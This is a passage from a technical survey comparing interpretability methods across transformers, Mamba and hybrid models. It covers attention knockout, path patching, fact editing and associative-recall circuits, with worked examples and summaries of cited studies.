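Part of the result follows from how fast and slow channels are defined. If a fast channel keeps 5% of its state per token, about 0.01% of a word's content is left three tokens later, so zeroing the entry removes almost nothing, whatever the channel holds. A slow channel that keeps 95% per token still has 86%. It is more informative to compare two groups of channels with equally large weights from the subject to the last token.

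### Whether a familiar pattern is evidence

Endy and colleagues answer Sharma and colleagues' doubts by noting that a simple implementation reproduces the knockout results seen in transformers. This argument has some force, because an intervention that merely damaged the network would be unlikely to hurt performance most when it blocks the subject, at one particular depth, in models of many sizes. Blocking the first token in the same way did little in Mamba. So zeroing entries does remove information that matters for the answer.

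The late drop for subject tokens doesn't show that the intervention removes the same thing as masking an edge. The drop also appears with Sharma and colleagues' intervention, which blocks a token for every later position, so we can't use it to tell which of the two operations on Mamba is the counterpart of attention knockout. A knockout that removed only half of the subject's contribution could also produce a late drop, though a shallower one.

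The argument also makes differences hard to interpret. If agreement with transformers validates the method, disagreement could mean either that Mamba works differently or that the method fails on Mamba. For example, the relation words in "Beats Music is owned by" fill the last three positions, which the convolution mixes before the recurrence begins. When Endy and colleagues block "is" and "owned" from the last position, both words still reach it inside the convolved value of "by". That alone could hide an early dependence on the relation. It could also contribute to Mamba-1's apparent reliance on its last token, because zeroing that token's own entry also removes traces of the three tokens before it. But Mamba-2 has the same convolution without the same reliance, so this mixing can't be the whole explanation.

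After the knockout, a more direct test at each layer is to change the blocked token's input to that layer, hold the other inputs fixed, and measure whether the output at the reading position changes. In a transformer it won't, but in Mamba the size of the change measures how much of the token's influence the substitute knockout fails to block, through the convolution and the step size together. This test would distinguish an incomplete knockout from a real difference in architecture, though it would not prove that two networks use the facts in the same way.

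### Recurrent layers that correct their own memory

Newer recurrent layers keep the convolution. *Muir* (2026), which proposes one such layer, describes a short convolution followed by SiLU as standard in modern linear attention, the broader family that includes Mamba-2. In *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026), queries, keys and values all go through both steps, so information from a neighbouring token can enter a position's query as well as the keys and values it reads. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), three quarters of the layers in Qwen3.5, a family of open hybrid models, use the earlier Gated DeltaNet, which has a convolution over four tokens, and the rest use full attention.

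Gated DeltaNet looks up what its memory already holds under the token's key and writes a correction towards the new value, rather than simply adding that value. Suppose token 1 has stored 4 under some key, and token 2 has the same key, a value of 6 and a write strength of 0.5, with no other forgetting. The layer writes half the difference, which is 1, and the memory becomes 5.

There are now two ways to remove token 1. Subtracting the 4 that it wrote leaves 1. Unrolling the update gives $5 = 0.5\cdot 4 + 0.5\cdot 6$, and deleting token 1's term leaves $0.5\cdot 6 = 3$, which is what the layer would have computed without token 1. Deleting token 2's term leaves 2, but without token 2 the memory would still hold 4, because token 2 overwrote half of token 1's value and the knockout doesn't undo that. Mamba's step size causes the same problem, except that here the overwriting depends on how closely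 the two keys match.

*DeltaTrace* (2026), an attribution method that scores each input token's influence on an answer, likewise passes a token's contribution back through every later memory update. Gated DeltaNet-2 has separate gates for erasing and writing. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) shows that the erase gate acts on channels of the key and the write gate on channels of the value. A researcher could therefore switch off a token's writing while keeping its erasing, or the reverse, but would have to decide which corresponds to blocking an attention edge.

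### Swapping memories in hybrid models

In a hybrid, researchers can use the original knockout on the attention layers, but it shows only part of the mechanism. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) gave hybrids a list of eight pairs such as "mango=wood" and asked for one of the values. In Qwen3.5-9B, one attention layer is the first to retrieve the answer, and the three Gated DeltaNet layers just before it determine which pair it looks up. When Zeng and colleagues replaced those three layers' output at the last position with their output from a prompt that asked about a different key, the model answered the other question in 99% of cases. Blocking edges in the attention layer would show where the lookup happens but not where the model determines what to look up.

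Removing the same three layers' contribution gave a much weaker result. The attention layer's weight on the correct pair fell from 0.83 to 0.06, but the model still answered every question correctly because later attention layers compensated. In the smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B, the equivalent removal cut accuracy to 13%. An unchanged answer after a knockout is therefore poor evidence that the removed route carries no information.

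Other studies intervene on a hybrid's whole memory. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) keeps either the attention layers' stored keys and values or the recurrent state from a text, and drops the other. With only the recurrent state, exact retrieval fell to zero. With only the keys and values, the model lost its language, persona and tone. This method separates the two kinds of memory cleanly, but it doesn't trace information from one token to another, which was the purpose of knockout.

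Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) come closer to answering that question in *The Key Handoff*. They replace the memory that a recurrent layer holds at the final token with the memory from a matched prompt in which one fact is different. Only the final token reads the replacement. They avoid removing components because, they argue, removal puts a model into a state it would not otherwise produce. In four of the seven hybrids they tested, replacing the memory in the recurrent layers after the last attention layer multiplied the odds of the answer that fits the new fact by 1.3 to 2.7.

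This is an interchange intervention, so the source prompt determines what the inserted memory represents, and the decay and any overwriting in it come from a real run. On a transformer, a researcher could do the same by replacing the keys and values that the final token attends to with those from the matched prompt. Both versions change the information about one fact available at one position, without requiring a Mamba equivalent of an attention weight.

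## Path patching where there are no attention heads

Attention knockout shows which token positions exchange information. Path patching shows which components exchange it, by changing what one component passes to another while leaving the first component's other effects alone. The method comes from work on a transformer with 144 attention heads. Mamba has no attention heads, but part of the method works on it unchanged.

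### Tracing a name through GPT-2

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to explain how GPT-2 small handles the name-completion task described earlier, which they call indirect object identification (IOI). For example, Mary and John visit a store, John hands someone a drink, and the model should supply "Mary". They measured the logit difference, which here is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John" before softmax. It averaged 3.56, and the correct name scored higher in 99.3% of sentences.

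If patching one head's output lowers the logit difference, the head may have contributed directly to the prediction of "Mary", or it may have influenced a later head that did. Path patching distinguishes the direct effect from the indirect one.

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a copy with three unrelated names, and store the activations of both runs.
2. Choose a sender, which is one head, and one or more receivers. A receiver can be the query, key or value input of a later head, or the residual stream at the very end.
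3. Run the original sentence again with the sender's output taken from the copy. Freeze every other head at its original output, but let the MLPs recompute.
4. Record what each receiver gets in this run.
5. Run the original sentence a last time, overwrite only the receivers with the recorded values, let everything after them run normally, and measure the logit difference.

Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards. They first used the final residual stream as the receiver and found three heads in layers 9 and 10, which they called name movers, that copy "Mary" to the last position. They then used the name movers' queries as receivers and found four heads in layers 7 and 8 that reduce the name movers' attention to "John". Using the values of those four heads as receivers, they found earlier heads that detect the repetition of "John". The finished circuit has 26 heads in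 seven classes and keeps 87% of the logit difference when all other heads are mean-ablated.

### Sets of paths

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths in any computation that can be drawn as a graph without loops. Their running example is a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to a residual stream:

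$$G(x) = f_1\big(f_0(x) + x\big) + f_0(x) + x$$

The input $x$ appears four times, once for each path from input to output. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give each path its own copy of $x$, so a researcher can change one path without changing the other three.

Let $f_0$ double its input and $f_1$ square its input. For $x = 1$, the output is $3^2 + 2 + 1 = 12$. We then take $f_0$'s output from a run on $x = 2$, which is 4 instead of 2.

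- If both $f_1$ and the output receive the new value, which is ordinary activation patching, the result is $5^2 + 4 + 1 = 30$.
- If only $f_1$ receives it, the result is $5^2 + 2 + 1 = 28$.
- If only the output receives it directly, the result is $3^2 + 4 + 1 = 14$.

Of the total change of 18, the route through $f_1$ accounts for 16 and the direct route for 2.

In the vocabulary of causal abstraction, path patching is a recursive interchange intervention. Geiger and colleagues define it with a base input $b$, a source input $s$, senders $H$, receivers $\mathbf{R}$ and frozen variables $F$. Each receiver $R$ first gets an intervention of its own:

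$$i_R = \mathrm{IntInv}\big(\mathcal{M}, \langle s, b\rangle, \langle H, F\setminus\{R\}\rangle\big)$$

Let $i_R$ be the value receiver $R$ takes when the senders have their values from $s$ and the frozen variables have theirs from $b$. The path patch then runs the model on $b$ with each receiver $R$ set to $i_R$. The intervention is recursive because each inserted value comes from a run that already contained an intervention.

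Because of the recursion, a path patch can insert a value that no input produces, which an ordinary interchange intervention cannot do. In the toy network, $f_1$ normally receives $3x$, which is a multiple of 3 whenever $x$ is a whole number, but the path patch gave it 5. A trained layer is not guaranteed to produce a sensible output from such a mixture.

### What the method takes from the transformer

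Wang and colleagues' procedure depends on three facts about GPT-2. Each component adds its output to the residual stream. The heads in a layer work separately, so each can be a sender by itself. And every head computes its query, key and value separately, so a researcher can tell whether a sender affects which positions a head attends to or what it copies from them.

The last two don't hold equally well in all transformers. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compares IOI circuits in the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 query heads in each layer but only 4 key-value heads, so every seven query heads share the same keys and values. A patch to one head's key input in Pythia therefore becomes a patch to seven heads in Qwen2.5-7B, unless the researcher's code creates a separate copy for that head, which the model itself doesn't have.

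In Mamba the additive residual stream survives. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, patch the edge from layer $i$ to a later layer $j$ by changing only what $j$ reads:

$$\text{input}_j^{\text{patched}} = \text{input}_j - \text{output}_i + \text{output}_i^{*}$$

where the star marks the value from the corrupted run. Say one entry of the residual stream is 10 when it reaches layer 39, and layer 15 contributed 4 of that. If layer 15 would have written 1 on the corrupted sentence, layer 39 now reads 7, while all other layers still read 10. The subtraction is exact, and it would work just as well in a transformer.

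Path patching is harder inside the block because a Mamba layer multiplies its two branches, and a product doesn't split into separate contributions that add up. Suppose that in one channel the recurrent branch is 3 and the gate is 2, so the output is 6. On the corrupted sentence both are 1, so the output is 1. Patching only the recurrent branch gives $1 \cdot 2 = 2$, a drop of 4. Patching only the gate gives $3 \cdot 1 = 3$, a drop of 3. These drops add up to 7, but patching both branches lowers the output by only 5.

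Attention also multiplies, since its weights multiply the values, but each head does this separately and keeps one key and one value per token. A Mamba-1 layer computes a single $B$ and a single $C$ at each token, and all its channels use them. An edge in Mamba-1 can therefore end at "layer 39, at the token *Mary*", but not at one head's entry for that token. Past that point, the token's content is in a state shared with other tokens.

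The short convolution is an exception. Before its nonlinearity, it is a weighted sum over neighbouring tokens, so a researcher can patch each neighbour's term separately. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso used this property.

### The same task in Mamba

They studied a Mamba-1 model with 370 million parameters and 48 layers, which gets about 96% of their IOI sentences right. They used sentences with three names because two made the task too easy and gave misleading results. In one example, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren visit an office, Lauren and Isaac then hand over a necklace, and the model should name "Lucas" as the recipient. They corrupted sentences by replacing one name or changing which names the second half repeats, always in a way that changed the right answer. They rescaled the logit difference so that 1 means the model behaves as it does on the original sentence and 0 means it behaves as it does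 on the corrupted one.

Resample ablation of each layer's input, one token position at a time, had the largest effects in layers 0 and 39. Zeroing each layer's output in turn again singled out those two. (About half the layers could go with little loss of accuracy. The same was true of GPT-2 small.)

A third experiment separated the two. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso fed corrupted values to the convolution in every layer, so that no layer could move task-relevant information between tokens. They then restored one layer at a time, always the one that helped most, until accuracy reached about 90%. They always restored layer 39 first. Layer 15 was also in every final set, while layer 0 was absent from 82% of them. Layer 0 evidently matters mostly for what it does to each token in place. They acknowledge that the test does not block transfers that are the same in both sentences, since the corrupted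 values contain them too.

In layer 39, names enter the recurrent state one token late. For example, "Isaac" enters at the comma that follows it. Patching the terms of layer 39's convolution one by one showed that this convolution, rather than an earlier layer, moves the name, because the effect came from the term that reads the previous token.

To see what the state holds, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso averaged the input to layer 39's recurrence just after each name. Subtracting one name's average and adding another's changed the model's answer to the new name more than 95% of the time. Averages from any of the first three name slots worked in the other two, but much less well in the fourth and fifth slots, where a name occurs for the second time. Something before layer 39 must therefore mark a name as repeated. The convolution can't do this because it reaches back only two tokens in this model.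 They did not identify which layer does.

### Edge attribution patching, position by position

With an embedding node, 48 layers and an output node, this graph has 1,225 possible edges. Testing each at every position of a 20-token sentence would take 24,500 patched runs per sentence. Edge attribution patching replaces them with an estimate from gradients. For an edge from $i$ to $j$ and a measure $M$ of performance, the estimated effect is

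$$\big(\text{output}_i^{*} - \text{output}_i\big)\cdot \nabla_{\text{input}_j} M$$

This score is the change in what layer $i$ writes, multiplied by how sensitive the result is to what layer $j$ reads. Because a gradient describes only small changes, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso apply the patches partially, in five to ten steps, and average the scores.

The standard method sums an edge's scores over all positions, so positive and negative scores can cancel. An edge that scores +0.4 at the first name and −0.4 at the fourth gets a total of zero and looks useless. Their positional version sums only over the entries of the vector and keeps one score per position. They then looked for the smallest set of edges that gave at least 85% accuracy.

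Layer 39 receives input from almost every earlier layer at the positions of the names. Its own output matters almost only at the last token, where it goes to layers 43 and 45 to 47 and directly to the model's output. Cutting all of layer 39's connections at other positions lowered accuracy only from 85.2% to 83.8%.

They also refined the version without positions, using ACDC. As Barez and colleagues describe it, this algorithm works backwards from the output, patches each edge instead of estimating its effect from gradients, and deletes edges whose effect falls below a threshold. The pruned graph, which had separate edges for the convolution's terms, the recurrence and the gate, reached 88% accuracy on new sentences and again showed the shift by one token. This confirmation is valuable because gradient estimates can be unstable, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that they vary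 a great deal from one input to another.

### Which parts of the comparison hold

| | GPT-2 small | Mamba, 370 million parameters | Same operation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic step | Exchange one contribution to the residual stream | Exchange one contribution to the residual stream | Yes |
| Sender | One head | One whole layer | No |
| Receiver | A head's query, key or value, or the output | A layer's input, or the output | Only for the output |
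| Between sender and receiver | Other heads frozen, MLPs recomputed | Only the direct connection | No |
| Sentences | Two names | Three names | No |
| Corrupted sentence | Three unrelated names | A different right answer | No |

The two methods differ in what can lie between sender and receiver. An effect that Wang and colleagues call direct may have passed through several MLPs. A Mamba block combines the roles of attention and MLP, so researchers cannot recompute one while freezing the other. An edge in Ensign and Garriga-Alonso's graph skips all the layers in between. A route that counts as one edge in GPT-2 may therefore be a chain of two or three edges in Mamba.

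The two circuits' scores are also less comparable than they look. GPT-2's circuit keeps 87% of the logit difference, while Mamba's 85% measures accuracy and was the target at which the search stopped.

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers from GPT-2 at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, as other heads took over their function. This doesn't show that Mamba has a bottleneck and GPT-2 lacks one, because the three heads are a small part of two layers, whereas Mamba's layer 39 is a complete layer. A fair comparison would remove whole attention layers from GPT-2, on the same three-name sentences.

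The two models may also differ in how they use position. Wang and colleagues found that the GPT-2 heads that suppress "John" send two signals, one about which name to avoid and one about where it first occurred. Reversing the positional signal changed the logit difference more than twice as much as reversing the name signal. In Mamba, the first three name slots are interchangeable, which suggests that position matters little there. However, the Mamba experiment replaced the names the model can choose from, whereas the GPT-2 experiment changed the signal about which one to rule out. In Mamba, that signal would more likely be in the fourth and fifth slots, where the averages did not transfer.

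Both circuits mark the repeated names and, late in the network, move the remaining name to the last token. This similarity supports a common high-level model with a few variables, but it doesn't establish that particular edges match.

### Severing paths during factual recall

Sharma and colleagues applied a related method to facts, adapted from an experiment by Meng's team on GPT models. On 400 facts in Mamba-2.8b, they patched the residual stream at one layer and token from the clean run into a corrupted run about another subject, and measured how much of the lost probability this recovered. They then repeated the patched run with one path severed, by holding the output of the recurrent branch, the gate, or the output of the whole block at its corrupted value at that token in every layer. If severing a path removes most of the recovery, the restored information flowed through that path.

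At the subject's last token, restoring the residual stream in layers before about 27 or 28 helped considerably. Severing any of the three paths reduced this benefit. Severing the block's output reduced it most, followed by the gate and then the recurrent branch. At the prompt's last token, restoration had almost no effect up to layer 46 and then recovered nearly everything. Severing the block's output or the recurrent branch at this token made a large difference in layers 47 to 50.

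Sharma and colleagues present these as results about three sets of parameters, including the output matrix $W_o$, and conclude that $W_o$ is important at both stages. They also note that severing the output severs the other two paths. The equation for the block shows how complete the overlap is. With $s$ for the recurrent branch and $g$ for the gate, the output is

$$o = W_o\,(s \circ g)$$

where $\circ$ multiplies channel by channel. If a researcher holds $s$ and $g$ at their corrupted values together, $o$ takes its corrupted value too, exactly. Severing the output is therefore the same as severing both branches at once, and none of the three runs measures $W_o$ alone. Severing the output will usually do the most damage, whatever $W_o$ does. In the earlier example with one channel, the three losses would be 4, 3 and 5.

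A transformer doesn't have this problem in the same form, because its attention and MLP outputs are added to the residual stream separately. The counterpart of severing a Mamba block's output would be severing both transformer outputs in the same run.

The name "recurrent path" can also mislead, because Sharma and colleagues replaced the recurrent branch's output at one token, not the state it carries forward. The token could still write to the state, and later tokens could still read it. The experiment therefore measures what the recurrence adds to a token's own vector. Blocking what the token passes on requires the substitute for knockout that the same team used elsewhere.

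### How much of a graph two architectures must share

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that the available paths depend on how a researcher writes the graph. An attention layer can be one node or twelve, and an activation can be one node or several parts that add up to it. None of these choices changes what the network computes, so there is no single correct list of edges to compare.

An edge-by-edge comparison requires a shared graph in which each node stands for a complete group of components in both networks, and a researcher can change each edge in both without disturbing the others. For a transformer and Mamba, the finest graph that clearly meets these conditions has whole layers as nodes, with one edge per pair of layers and token position. GPT-2's circuit would first have to be redrawn at that level, and it would then no longer show most of what made it informative, such as the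 difference between changing a head's query and changing its value.

More detailed comparisons are possible if they are qualitative. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, path-patched a 24-layer Mamba on induction, the task of continuing a repeated pattern, such as predicting "B" after "A B … A". They patched recurrent states while keeping the other layers' states fixed, and found that layer 17 mattered most. In that layer, the convolution combines A and B at the position one token after B. In a transformer, one head copies A to B's position and a later head finds it there. Wang, Ge and colleagues conclude that both architectures implement the same algorithm, though they did not measure the similarity.

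The transformer side of that comparison is a simplification too, so two networks can both fit the textbook account of induction and still differ in what it leaves out. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested that account in a two-layer transformer. The paths in the account explained 28.2% of the two induction heads' effect on the loss, and reaching 73.5% required adding many more.

Kale and colleagues avoid the problem by using a coarse graph across models and a fine one within each. In one of their stories, for example, a ball belongs to Alice, Alice is in the garden, and the model is asked where the ball is. They copied the residual stream at the final token from one story into another that places Alice somewhere else. If the copied vector encodes "Alice", the model should answer with her location in the new story. This method works in any model with a residual stream, and they tested it on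 twelve transformers and hybrids. In all twelve, the effect of "Alice" peaked just before the layer that contributed most to converting her name into her location, and that layer always contained attention.

They then turned to parts that some models lack. In four hybrids they ran a path patch with a recurrent layer as sender and an attention layer as receiver. They took the recurrent layer's output from a run about Bob, inserted it into the run about Alice, recorded the input to the later attention layer, and moved that input into the new story. The patch shifted part of the answer to Bob's location and weakened Alice's. In one hybrid, Nemotron-H, control layers that contribute almost nothing to the name produced nearly as much of the shift to Bob but left Alice's answer almost intact, a difference that a researcher measuring only the new answer would have missed.

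The results also show how much a count depends on the graph. The step from name to place was spread over the equivalent of 1.7 to 2.0 attention layers in hybrids that alternate the two kinds of layer, and over 2.9 to 8.0 in models with attention in every layer. The step is therefore more concentrated in the hybrids by absolute count, but less concentrated as a fraction of each model's attention layers.

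Mixture-of-experts models raise a different difficulty because their graph changes with the input. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a router sends every token to a small subset of experts, which are alternative MLPs (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *When Are Experts Misrouted?*). If the corrupted sentence makes the router choose differently, patching an edge into that layer can activate an expert that never ran on the original sentence. The researcher can hold the router's choice fixed and change only the experts' input, or let the choice change as well. These are different interventions, though both appear to patch the same edge. The router's choice can also affect results by itself, as Yoon and colleagues changed how often two models solved competition mathematics problems by adjusting only the last layer's router.

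## Finding the part that plays the same role

Path patching can't be applied directly across two networks that have no matching parts. A researcher can instead establish what a component does in a transformer, then search the other network for whatever does the same thing, regardless of its name or shape. Whether the match is valid depends on how the researcher tests for that function, and several common tests are less strict than they appear.

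### An early site without an early component

In activation patching experiments on factual recall in a transformer, restoring clean activations helps recover the correct answer at two sites: the subject's last token in early-to-middle layers, and the prompt's last token in late layers. Restoring MLP outputs has an effect at the early site, while restoring attention outputs has an effect mostly at the late one.

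Sharma and colleagues compared Mamba-2.8b with Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of similar size. The residual-stream patches described earlier revealed both sites in Mamba. They also restored the outputs of single Mamba components over windows of ten layers. The recurrent branch had a strong effect only at the late site, much like attention in the transformer. The whole block's output had strong effects at both sites. The gate had a larger effect at the early site than at the late one, but its effects were very weak. Unlike the transformer's MLPs, no Mamba component had a strong effect only at the early site.

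The weak result for the gate is hard to interpret because the block multiplies the gate by the recurrent branch. Suppose that in one channel both are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Restoring either one alone gives $0 \cdot 1 = 0$, although the clean output needs both. A gate that was essential to recall could therefore look unimportant in this experiment.

Sharma and colleagues also compared Mamba and Pythia without looking at individual components. For each relation, they replaced everything between the subject's vector at a chosen layer and the final answer with one linear function, estimated from five examples. The function got more than half the answers right for 10 of 26 relations in Mamba and 11 of 26 in Pythia. In both models it did badly on relations with many possible answers. At this level of detail the two models recall facts in much the same way, but the result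 doesn't show which weights supply the facts.

### Three candidates for one edit

To find those weights, Sharma and colleagues used ROME, which rewrites a fact in a transformer by changing the second matrix of an MLP. Mamba-1 has three projection matrices that could take the place of that matrix. $W_a$ feeds the convolution and the recurrence, $W_g$ feeds the gate, and $W_o$ is the output projection. They kept the rest of the method the same.

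They tested edits to each matrix at every layer on 2,000 facts and measured three rates. Efficacy is the share of edits after which the new answer is more probable than the old one. Generalisation is the same share on reworded prompts. Specificity is the share of related subjects that keep their own answers. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which a single low rate reduces more than it reduces an ordinary average. For example, rates of 99%, 95% and 30% have an ordinary average of 75% but a harmonic mean of 56%.

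The gate matrix, $W_g$, looked like the structural counterpart of a transformer's MLP. Any effect the gate had was concentrated at the subject's last token, as with an MLP. Its output also bypasses the convolution and the recurrence, just as an MLP connects to attention only through the residual stream. Editing $W_g$ worked at many layers, but efficacy and generalisation dropped suddenly at some middle layers. On their project page, Sharma and colleagues call $W_g$ "an unpredictable mediator after layer 30". Edits to $W_a$ generalised poorly in early layers. $W_o$ gave the best overall score, though it too declined after about layer 43.

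Sharma and colleagues connect the success of $W_o$ with the block output's stronger effect at the subject's last token. The block's structure also gives a reason to expect this success, since an edit to $W_o$ adds its new vector directly to the residual stream, as an edit to an MLP's second matrix does. An edit to $W_g$ can only change the multiplier for each channel, and SiLU keeps that multiplier above about −0.28. If the recurrent branch is 0 in a channel, the product stays 0 whatever the multiplier is. An edit to $W_a$ has to pass through the convolution and the recurrence, where it also alters the step size and the information available to later tokens. $W_o$ could therefore be the easiest matrix to edit even if the fact came from somewhere else.

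### Why a successful edit doesn't locate a fact

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether edits work best where patching finds the fact. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a transformer, completes correctly. Their rewrite score is the share of the possible improvement that an edit achieves:

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

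where $p$ is the probability of the new answer. An edit that raises it from 0.10 to 0.91 scores 0.90.

ROME's edit success averaged 99% at layer 6, its default for this model, and over 96% at every other layer tested except the last. But patching located many of the facts well away from the layers researchers usually edit, such as in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. At layer 6, edits were slightly less successful on facts with a larger patching effect there (a correlation of −0.13), and at most layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the patching effect raised this to 94.8%.

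Injecting a false fact may be the wrong edit to compare with patching, so Hase and colleagues tried others, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. The closest match was an edit that trains the model to give the right answer when noise has corrupted the subject, which is the situation patching repairs. Even for that edit, patching explained only about 3% more of the variation than the choice of layer did.

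They suggest this happens because a transformer accumulates information over many layers, so a strong write at one layer can override what the others supply. Patching measures where the information is during a run, while editing measures where a new write can change the answer, so they don't conclude that patching is wrong.

All of these edits were to transformer MLPs, but the argument applies to Mamba too. Sharma and colleagues, who cite this work, got high scores from editing each of the three matrices over a range of early-to-middle layers. If a successful edit showed where a fact is stored, the fact would have to be stored in all three matrices and in many layers at once. $W_o$ works well as a substitute for the MLP matrix when the goal is to change an answer, but its high score is only weak evidence that it stores facts the way an MLP does.

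### Associative recall inside one layer

A task alone can define some roles. In associative recall, a model reads pairs such as "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1" and then a query, "C", and must answer "3". Transformers typically solve this task by induction, copying each key to its value's position in one layer and looking up the match in a later layer.

In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained small models of seven architectures on lists of 32 key-value pairs. They corrupted the relevant key, then restored the clean vector at one position in the input to the second layer. The first layer has already copied the key to the value's position if restoring that position recovers the answer, and has already retrieved the answer if restoring the query's position recovers it. The table gives the probability of the right answer, in percent, for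 the largest models. DeltaNet is the predecessor of Gated DeltaNet, and Based alternates short convolutions with linear attention.

| | Clean | Key corrupted | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |

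This evidence suggests that Mamba does the task without induction, because its first layer produces the answer directly. Arora and colleagues then looked inside that layer. Mamba failed completely without its short convolution, or with one that covered a single token, and succeeded once the convolution covered two. They also restored the convolution's output instead of the layer's. In nine of the ten models that had learned the task to any degree, the first layer's convolution had moved the key's information to the position just after the value, where the next key in the list appears. The tenth model moved it to the value itself, in the second layer.

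Mamba also pairs each key with its value before looking anything up. It does both within one layer, so a patch between layers can't separate the two steps. Arora and colleagues now count this as induction. The first experiment used the same operation at the same named site in every architecture, but in Mamba that site comes after the step the experiment was meant to detect.

*On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) shows theoretically how a single layer can do this. The convolution places the vectors for the previous and current tokens side by side. The recurrence stores the pair under a compressed version of the key, and the output projection selects the half that holds the value. The pair is complete at the value's own position, one token earlier than in most of Arora and colleagues' models.

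A Mamba trained on ordinary text has the same delay. Wang, Ge and colleagues path-patched a 130-million-parameter Mamba on sequences of the form "A B … A". Replacing layer 17's recurrent state lowered the score for "B" by 8.1 to 10.2 on average, depending on the distance between the two As. Replacing the state of layer 20, the next most important layer, lowered it by at most 2.0. Within layer 17, replacing the recurrence's input at the token after the first "B" lowered the score by 9.1 to 16.8, while replacing the input at neighbouring positions changed the score by about 0.5 at most.

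Wang, Ge and colleagues claim that transformers and Mamba run the same algorithm, which is fair if the high-level model has two steps, pairing neighbours and looking up a match. But a patch has to change position between the architectures, because a transformer stores the pair at "B", between two layers, while Mamba stores it one token later, between the convolution and the recurrence of a single layer.

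Architecture also does not determine which mechanism a model learns. Arora and colleagues designed a second task in which a grammar generates the text and a key can be several tokens away from its value. Mamba with its convolution again retrieved the answer within one layer. Mamba without the convolution still learned this task, reaching 93.4% at the largest size, but it used the transformer's two-layer mechanism. Restoring the value's position now recovered most of the answer. Two Mamba models with the same behaviour can thus need different intervention sites.

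### Gather and aggregate heads

Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, defined a role using MMLU, a multiple-choice test in which a model reads four options and answers with a letter. In their account, a gather head first condenses each option into the vector at its last token, usually a line break. An aggregate head in a later layer then lets the final position compare these vectors and pick the right option.

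To find the heads in Llama-3.1-8B, a transformer, researchers removed layers from the end until the MMLU score collapsed, and kept the smallest model that still worked. That model reached 66.3% on MMLU with only one head in each of its last two layers, 16 and 17. Zeroing either head reduced the score to about 25%, which is what guessing gives. Scores on tests that depend on knowledge rather than retrieval stayed at 39%.

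The same search in two SSMs also found a few heads in two layers. One of these SSMs, Falcon-Mamba-7B, is a Mamba-1 model, so its "heads" are single channels. Bick and colleagues then restricted the surviving gather heads to reading within an option, and the surviving aggregate heads to reading the last tokens of options. They report that all three models still matched their unmodified counterparts on MMLU. The match can't be exact for Falcon-Mamba, because keeping four aggregate channels had already reduced its score to 86% of its previous level. The restriction is also incomplete in that model, because the convolution mixes nearby tokens before any mask applies.

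The evidence for a shared mechanism is stronger for Falcon-Mamba than for the other SSM, Llamba-8B. Bick's team made Llamba by training Mamba-2 layers to imitate Llama's, and its gather and aggregate heads are in the same two layers as Llama's, so Llamba may have copied the mechanism rather than learned it independently. Falcon-Mamba's gather and aggregate heads are in layers 35 and 36 of 64, also near the middle.

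Counting heads is a poor way to compare the models because their heads differ in size. Llama keeps 98% of its score with one aggregate head, Llamba keeps 95% with two, and Falcon-Mamba keeps 86% with four. Bick and colleagues infer that each SSM head is weaker. But a Llama head outputs 128 numbers per token, while a Falcon-Mamba head is a single Mamba-1 channel that outputs one, so Falcon-Mamba's four heads output far fewer numbers than Llama's one.

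They also argue that SSMs spread retrieval over many redundant heads. Disabling 20 of the most important heads lowered Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU score from 68.1% to 38.1%, but Llamba-8B's only from 60.7% to 59.0%. The smaller models don't fit this pattern as well. Disabling ten heads lowered Llamba-3B's score by 9.9 points and the corresponding Llama's by only 7.2, although disabling more heads had little further effect on Llamba-3B.

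A transplant tests the role more directly than a removal. Bick and colleagues built a version of Llamba by training each layer separately to imitate its Llama counterpart. It scored 33% on MMLU, against Llama's 67%, but came close to Llama on tests of knowledge. They then put Llama's original layers back one at a time. Most had little effect or lowered the score, but layer 17 raised it to 50%. The aggregate head found earlier accounted for the rise to 44%, and a second head in the same layer accounted for the rest. So this version lacked the function these heads perform. A Mamba-2 layer may still be able to perform it, since the regular Llamba-8B scores 60.7% without any attention.

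Bick and colleagues contrast their finding with Arora and colleagues' result that SSMs retrieve directly, and attribute the difference to small models and synthetic tasks. Part of the difference must come from where the intervention is made, because patching inside the layer revealed a two-step process in the small models too.

Wang, Ge and colleagues searched for matching parts without using a task. They extracted features, meaning directions in the residual stream that each respond to a recognisable pattern, from Mamba and a small Pythia model. For each Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most strongly. The average correlation was 0.74, compared with 0.76 between two Pythia models that differed only in their random seed. The best matches were mostly simple features that respond to one particular token. This shows that the two networks detect many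 of the same things, but features active on the same words can still have different effects on the output.

### Steering a state and steering a stream

A steering intervention adds to or rescales a model's internal values to change its behavior. Because it doesn't have to reproduce any step of the original computation, it is easy to carry over to a new architecture but hard to use as evidence of equivalence.

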